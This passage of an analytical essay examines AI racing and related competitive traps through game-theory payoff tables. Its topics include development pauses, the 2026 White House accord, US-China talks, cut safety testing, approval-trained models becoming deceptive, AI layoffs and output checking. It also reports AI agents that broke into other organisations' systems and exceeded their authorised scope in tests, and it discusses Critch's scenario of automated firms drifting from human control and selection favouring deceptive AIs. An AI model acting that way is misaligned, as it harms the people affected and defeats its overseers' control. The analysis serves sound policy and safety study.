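- Late in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions contradict the simplest version of the racing argument, in which competition leaves a developer no choice, because the companies did slow down. The decisions also count against the premise that racing is always the better move, unless the companies were acting against their own interests.

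But a company can also hold back a model out of self-interest. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of later is worth 30 to the company, but there is a 20% chance that the model will break into somebody's systems. If a break-in would cost the company 200 in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, the expected loss is 40, so releasing now is worth 30 − 40 = −10 and the company waits, whatever its rivals do. If a break-in would cost it only 100, the expected loss is 20, so releasing now is worth 10 and the company goes ahead. Neither calculation includes the losses of outsiders.

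OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons of this kind, because both companies' agents had already broken into other organisations' systems during tests. An AI system that evades its restrictions can also damage the company that runs it or expose its secrets. After the break-ins, the Federal Trade Commission, the American regulator for consumer protection and competition, opened an investigation into several AI companies. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the investigation covers possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm expects the commission to compel executives to testify.

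The competitive harm from the pauses is harder to estimate. The August pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it can't have fallen far behind its competitors. Giving up a planned flagship release or pausing with no fixed end is a larger sacrifice. But OpenAI may have judged that releasing an unreliable model would hurt it more than releasing one late.

The pauses are therefore strong evidence that developers respond to dangers they expect to harm them directly. They are weaker evidence about how developers respond to dangers that would fall mostly on the public or appear only years later. A developer that sincerely paused to avoid harm to itself could still be unable or unwilling to stop alone for these other dangers.

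### Leaders who reject a slowdown

The racing argument also depends on everyone preferring joint restraint, and some of the most powerful people in the race say they don't. In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If he meant it, he believes companies can deal with the risks separately, and he isn't continuing only because his competitors are.

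Meta's leaders disagree about superintelligence, however. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people could hardly stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he urged researchers to depart from the "default path". With leaders this divided, the company may not have a single ranking of outcomes that a payoff table could represent.

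President Trump rejected the slowdown too. Homeland Security News Wire attributes this to fear of losing ground to China, which would fit the racing argument, but his own words suggest other reasons as well. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and VOA quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good". He also opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it.

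Trump's opposition to any international rules suggests he prefers a joint race to a joint slowdown. He may be posturing before a negotiation, but if he means what he says, he isn't trapped in a race he would rather avoid. Other American politicians disagree. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on the chips China can buy. So China could object in this way even if its leaders were as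 afraid of AI as Amodei is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unrestrained race is worth 40 to each country once they allow for the danger, and that slowing down together would raise the total from 80 to 100. If the slowdown preserved an American lead and divided the 100 into 70 and 30, the United States would gain 30 and China would lose 10. China would refuse, but that would not necessarily mean it opposed restraint, since a division of 55 and 45 would leave both countries better off than racing. They would still be in a paradoxical interaction, but they would have to bargain over the division to get out of it.

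### The White House accord

The Trump administration responded to the safety concerns with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

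The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It asks each company for four layers of control:

- measures to monitor models during training and use, and to stop them hacking or entering systems they shouldn't;
- an internal team to check that those measures work and fix any problems;
- an outside auditor to check them independently;
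- an independent committee of the board to review the audits and make sure that the company acts on them.

These controls could prevent accidents, but they do little to change a race. The accord contains no limit on the speed of development. Each company hires its own auditors, who report to a committee of its board. Unless someone passes the reports on, a rival can't use them to decide whether it is safe to slow down.

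The accord also has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that would have broken an unwritten promise to its competitors has little more reason to keep this one. Any effect would have to come from reputation, from leaders who take their promises seriously, or from other laws. For example, a regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a meeting on 3 December at which the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. Outsiders will find it much easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor on time than whether the auditor has seen everything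 that matters.

Changing liability law might do more. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. Baker Botts writes that the group will consider whether existing liability law can hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing. If companies had to pay for more of the damage they caused, caution would be profitable in more cases, even without an agreement. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the group, is evidently concerned about a cartel as well as the race, since he has also warned companies against using safety to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

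### Talks between the United States and China

The U.S. and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk, agreeing in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before a November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

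Most of these measures would help states that race because they misread each other. A government that sees a cyberattack by an escaped AI system could use the channel to learn that nobody had ordered it. Shared testing methods might also bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer together. Neither measure would restrain a government that races because it expects to gain by getting ahead.

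The most definite result so far is a reported agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent described the agreement after the summit, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Without a text, the two sides can later disagree about what counts as a military decision or as involvement.

Inspectors would struggle to verify even a written version. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machines' recommendations. Each side would gain by letting its officers review recommendations faster than the other side's,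 and neither could easily see how long the other's officers were taking.

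## Pressure to deploy and adopt AI

AI developers compete to build systems faster and to release them sooner. Their customers then compete to adopt those systems sooner, and the people who work with them decide how carefully to check the output. Haste at any of these stages is a paradoxical interaction if everyone who hurries ends up worse off than if nobody had. But those who hurry may instead gain while other people bear the damage, or the haste may be ordinary competition that gives buyers better or cheaper products.

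### Testing before release

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it spent testing new models for dangers. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days for the later o3. People involved said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should be more cautious with such models.

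*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the tests. Some of the reduction in testing may be harmless, because testers can reuse methods they developed for earlier models, but the sources also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. It is harder to tell whether rivals caused the haste, since a company with no close rival would also want to sell its product sooner.

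Suppose two developers share a market worth 100. If they release at the same time, each gets 50. If only one cuts its testing short, it releases first and gets 65, leaving 35 for the other. Cutting testing short also has a net cost to the developer, d, which is what it loses through accidents, lawsuits and lost customers minus what it saves on tests.

| Cost of short testing to the developer (d) | What both developers do | Result for them |
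|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Test briefly | Better off than if both had tested thoroughly |
| Between 0 and 15 | Test briefly | Worse off than if both had tested thoroughly |
| Above 15 | Test thoroughly | No race |

In the middle row, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If d is 5, for example, T = 60, R = 50, P = 45 and S = 35. In the top row, they are content to hurry, and other people bear any damage. A law making developers pay for slightly more of that damage could move them from the top row to the middle one. They would still test too briefly, but they would now welcome a rule requiring everyone to test longer.

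Customers may benefit from the haste if getting the model earlier matters more to them than its faults. This is plausible when a model sometimes gives wrong answers about spreadsheets, but much less plausible for the dangers that worried the testers, such as the use of models in biological attacks. Most victims of such an attack would be neither customers nor developers. Skimping on tests may therefore be a trap for developers when the faults are ordinary, but it mainly harms outsiders when the risk is dangerous misuse.

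### Models trained to win

Developers and their customers can also adjust a model to beat its competitors. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The training had four steps:

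1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story.
2. Another AI model, playing 20 people with different life stories, commented on the messages and chose between them.
3. The researchers trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
4. The trained model competed against the original on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories.

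The trained models usually won slightly more than half of these contests. With the second version of the training, Llama won about 56% in sales and 55% in elections, and Qwen won about 58% on social media. A separate AI model then checked the messages for harmful content, and the table gives the share it flagged before and after this training.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
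|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one case, the trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. In another, it described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention that material.

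The percentages in the paper's summary make the effect look larger and neater than it was. The 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts was an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose by about 40%, or three or four more pitches, and its sales hardly improved. The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

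Tests on a simulated audience can show that training a model for approval may make it less truthful even when nobody asks it to deceive. They are weaker evidence of how much deception a real market would reward, because the simulated customers never received the product and so couldn't return it, complain or warn anyone. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. They also tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, but these people didn't receive the product either. The results also depended on the audience. When the simulated people were described only by age, sex, income and similar details, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

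The experiment doesn't show a race to the bottom, because no rival responded to the trained model. If every seller used such training and total sales stayed the same, the gains would cancel out, but each seller would still have paid for the training. That would be a paradoxical interaction, and the deceived buyers would be worse off too. If better pitches persuaded people to buy more, all the sellers could profit, and the deception would harm only buyers. Elections are a better example of a paradoxical interaction, because candidates compete for a fixed number of votes.

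### Firms that lay off their customers

A firm that replaces its workers with AI saves their wages, but the workers then have less to spend. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that sell to one another's workers and so share the lost sales.

Suppose there are ten such firms, and a task costs 100 in wages or 70 with AI. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of their income through new work or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the ten firms' products. Each automated task therefore reduces workers' income by 70 and the firms' sales by 35, and the firms share the lost sales equally. The firm that automates saves 30 and loses 3.5 in sales, while the other nine lose 31.5 in total. The table shows a firm's change in profit per task if each firm automates either everything or nothing.

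| The firm | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its workers | R = 0 | S = −31.5 |
| Automates | T = 26.5 | P = −5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure as the shared bill. Every firm automates, and all ten earn less than if none had. The workers lose too, so automation doesn't simply transfer income from workers to owners. In general, if automating a task saves a firm s and reduces the combined sales of N firms by ℓ, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when s is between ℓ/N and ℓ.

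With these spending habits, the all-or-nothing dilemma arises only while AI costs more than 65% of the wage it replaces. Below that, full automation benefits the owners but harms the workers. If AI cost 30 instead of 70, for example, a firm would save 70 per task, and all ten firms would be 35 per task better off after automating everything.

A milder trap remains if some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose AI costs 30, and the cost of fitting it into the firm rises steadily from 0 for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. A firm acting alone automates until this second cost reaches 70 − 3.5, which is 66.5% of its tasks. The ten firms would together profit most if each stopped at 35%. Automation would then add 6.1 to profits, averaged over all tasks, compared with 1.2 when each firm decides alone. Workers' income would fall by about a quarter instead of nearly half.

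More competition makes this worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A firm with no competitors would bear all of them and stop automating at 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that AI that produces more per task widens the gap, since each firm automates to take customers from the others and these gains cancel out. They concede that their measure of welfare leaves out the benefit of lower prices, which would let people buy more with their money.

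In the model, a tax on profits shrinks every payoff by the same proportion, so automating remains the dominant choice. A basic income paid to everyone doesn't change the firms' choice either, because it raises their sales whether or not they automate. Retraining helps if it leads to better-paid work, because less spending is lost. A tax of 31.5 on each automated task would make a firm pay for the losses it causes the other nine, turning its gain of 26.5 into a loss of 5.

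The conclusion depends heavily on where the saved money goes. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, and what the firms pay for AI never returns as sales. In an extension where owners spend part of their profits on these products, the externality disappears if the share they spend is at least ℓ/s. That share is half when AI costs 30, but when AI costs 70, even spending all their profits would not be enough. The model also assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, which is unrealistic for most industries. If they spent 1%, each automated task would remove only 0.7 of sales from the industry, and the rest of the loss would fall on firms in other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect layoffs in many industries to reinforce one another, but their model includes only one industry.

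### Why firms adopt AI

The layoff model predicts that mass layoffs will coincide with falling profits. According to the paper, displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale, so the model describes a possible trap but does not show that firms are in one.

They do cite cases of firms replacing people with AI. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, and AI was among the main stated reasons in over half the cases. But a company may replace people because AI does the work more cheaply, because it fears rivals with lower costs, or because investors admire companies that use AI. It may also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

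These motives should affect profits differently. If AI is profitable by itself, adopting it should raise a firm's profits even when its rivals don't adopt it. If the firm adopts AI only to keep up, AI should keep its profits from falling but not raise them. If the firm is following fashion, AI should do neither. Layoff announcements don't show which motive a firm had. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research that found large productivity gains from AI, which supports the first explanation. They also cite research that found that firms invest in automation after the press examines how they treat their workers.

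On this evidence, much adoption could be ordinary competition. A firm that cuts costs and lowers prices may hurt its rivals and the workers it dismisses, but it benefits its customers. The trap begins only when the total spending lost to layoffs exceeds the savings.

### Shorter hours or more output

Higher productivity could also let people keep their jobs and work less. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that the working week would eventually shrink to 15 hours. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) blames competition for the prediction's failure. A firm that used its higher productivity to shorten hours would lose ground to firms that used theirs to produce more, so all firms produce more. Dasdan argues that this competition and the AI race are both many-player prisoner's dilemmas in which agreements are hard to enforce.

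The paper contains much more argument than measurement. Output per hour has grown about eightfold since Keynes wrote, and people commonly work between 1,350 and 2,200 hours a year, compared with the 780 he expected. These figures come from other researchers, and they show that hours stayed long but not that firms had a dominant reason to keep them long. People may also have preferred more goods to more leisure. The historical record Dasdan cites also fits the theory poorly, because annual hours in industrial countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, while firms competed throughout. Most of that decline came before the 1970s, so competition alone can't explain why it then stopped.

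Dasdan also applies the prisoner's dilemma too broadly. One of the paper's test cases is bank runs, but in the standard model a depositor does best to leave her money in the bank if everyone else does, so a bank run is closer to a stag hunt. On the paper's "Tragedy Index", governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than preventing nuclear war or climate change, but this ranking depends on how one scores each condition. The paper's main evidence that competition overrides attempts to control weapons is that Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But countries already at war are a poor guide to what companies or peaceful states would do. Dasdan calls the paper preliminary and says he wrote it with help from AI.

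Longer hours are a paradoxical interaction between firms only if the owners would prefer that every firm shorten them. If the owners instead profit from the extra output, the harm falls on the workers. Buyers gain when firms use higher productivity to make more goods and sell them for less. Workers are also buyers, so cheaper goods may partly make up for their lost leisure.

### Checking the output

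Anyone who uses AI at work has to decide how much of its output to check. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes five strategies, from the most effort to the least:

- arguing with the system and accepting a conclusion only after working through the reasons oneself;
- developing the work together over several rounds;
- letting the system draft, then checking the draft before using it;
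- checking carefully only when a mistake would be serious;
- accepting the output unless an error is obvious.

In the model, people change strategy depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how tiring it is to check. Those who care most about getting a lot done tend to settle on the last strategy, which Hila calls throughput lock-in. They check little, so they notice few errors and see no reason to check more. Suppose 10% of a system's answers are wrong and a user who doesn't check notices one error in five. She sees errors in only 2% of the answers and concludes that the system is 98% reliable.

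Hila argues that such choices, each sensible for the person making it, can together create a prisoner's dilemma that lowers everyone's standards of evidence. Suppose ten colleagues rely on each other's reports. Checking a report takes its author 30 minutes and saves her 10 minutes later. It also saves each of the other nine 5 minutes.

| She | The other nine check | The other nine don't check |
|---|---|---|
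| Checks | R = 25 | S = −20 |
| Doesn't check | T = 45 | P = 0 |

The payoffs are minutes saved. Each colleague does better by not checking, whatever the others do, so nobody checks and each misses a saving of 25 minutes. Hila proposes that groups and institutions set standards that commit their members to checking. In this example, an employer could allow time for it. If the employer rewards people only for the number of reports they finish, a careful worker also falls behind her colleagues, which makes it more tempting not to check.

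The dilemma can disappear as AI improves. If the system made a tenth as many errors, a half-hour check would save everyone together 5.5 minutes instead of 55, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Checking would still be worthwhile if the remaining errors were rare but disastrous. Bastani and Cachon, in a working paper that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite, argue that more reliable AI makes it prohibitively expensive to motivate people to oversee it properly.

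Hila does not measure how people behave and presents the paths between strategies only as plausible. Whether unchecked work is a paradoxical interaction depends on who reads it. The ten colleagues are in one because each suffers from the others' mistakes. When a company publishes unchecked articles for strangers, it saves time but harms outsiders rather than itself, so the interaction is not paradoxical.

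### Handing over control

Firms that gain by checking AI less may eventually stop supervising it altogether. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical scenario in which this could end in human extinction without any one person or AI system causing it.

In the story, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions and soon does most of their work. Companies that keep human managers are slower and fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until together they can mine, build and manufacture without human help. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove harm in court. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. By the time people understand that the companies no longer serve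 them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch tells two more versions of the story, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers and one in which banks automate to keep up, and both end the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue regardless of which people or systems carry out each step. He compares it to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Correcting a single AI system or closing one company would therefore not be enough, and he recommends reducing the competitive pressure itself.

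Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment means making AI systems pursue what their users want), objected that the story works only if the systems are badly aligned. He argued that an automated chief executive that pursued its board's goals would recognize the danger and tell the board. It could earn as much as any competitor and still use the proceeds for people. Christiano also thought that protecting human interests would cost too little for competition to eliminate the companies that did it. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of her income while the average is 99% would lose about half her share of the world's wealth by the time the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

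Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first the board meets its automated chief executive often and corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even after the system warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they can't agree to stop, partly because competition law restricts such agreements. Small errors accumulate over many decisions. Critch compared this to multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times, which gives practically zero, but the comparison assumes that the errors compound and nobody corrects them. Christiano answered that a system which keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment.

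They disagree mainly about how much a company must give up to supervise its AI. A company can survive without an agreement if keeping its AI aligned takes a small fraction of its profits, but not if supervision takes away most of its speed. The number of parties matters too. One company among thousands can't prevent the disaster by slowing down, so it may keep going even if its AI predicts the disaster correctly. The governments of the largest economies can impose rules on those companies and are few enough to bargain with each other. Another critic of the story thought these governments would act to save their own lives.

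The early part of Critch's story is ordinary competition, because automation brings people cheaper goods. It becomes a paradoxical interaction once every board would rather that all of them slowed down. By then the competition is harming outsiders, such as workers and customers, who have no say in the boards' decisions, but it kills the owners too.

Selection could produce a similar result even if nobody chose rationally. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will vary, that developers will copy the successful ones, and that competition between companies and armies will favour systems that are good at gaining influence, including by deception. This resembles the population model in which defectors multiply. It is a paradoxical interaction only to the extent that the companies and armies choosing the systems would all prefer to choose safer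 ones. Unlike animals, AI systems have developers who can decide which traits to copy, so the argument depends on whether competition leaves those developers free to choose.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry beyond companies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens, and they may have less power to demand better treatment. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Some leaders and owners might prefer this outcome as long as they kept control, while everyone else lost out. The outcome would be collectively irrational for them too only if they eventually lost control and would have preferred a world that still depended on people.
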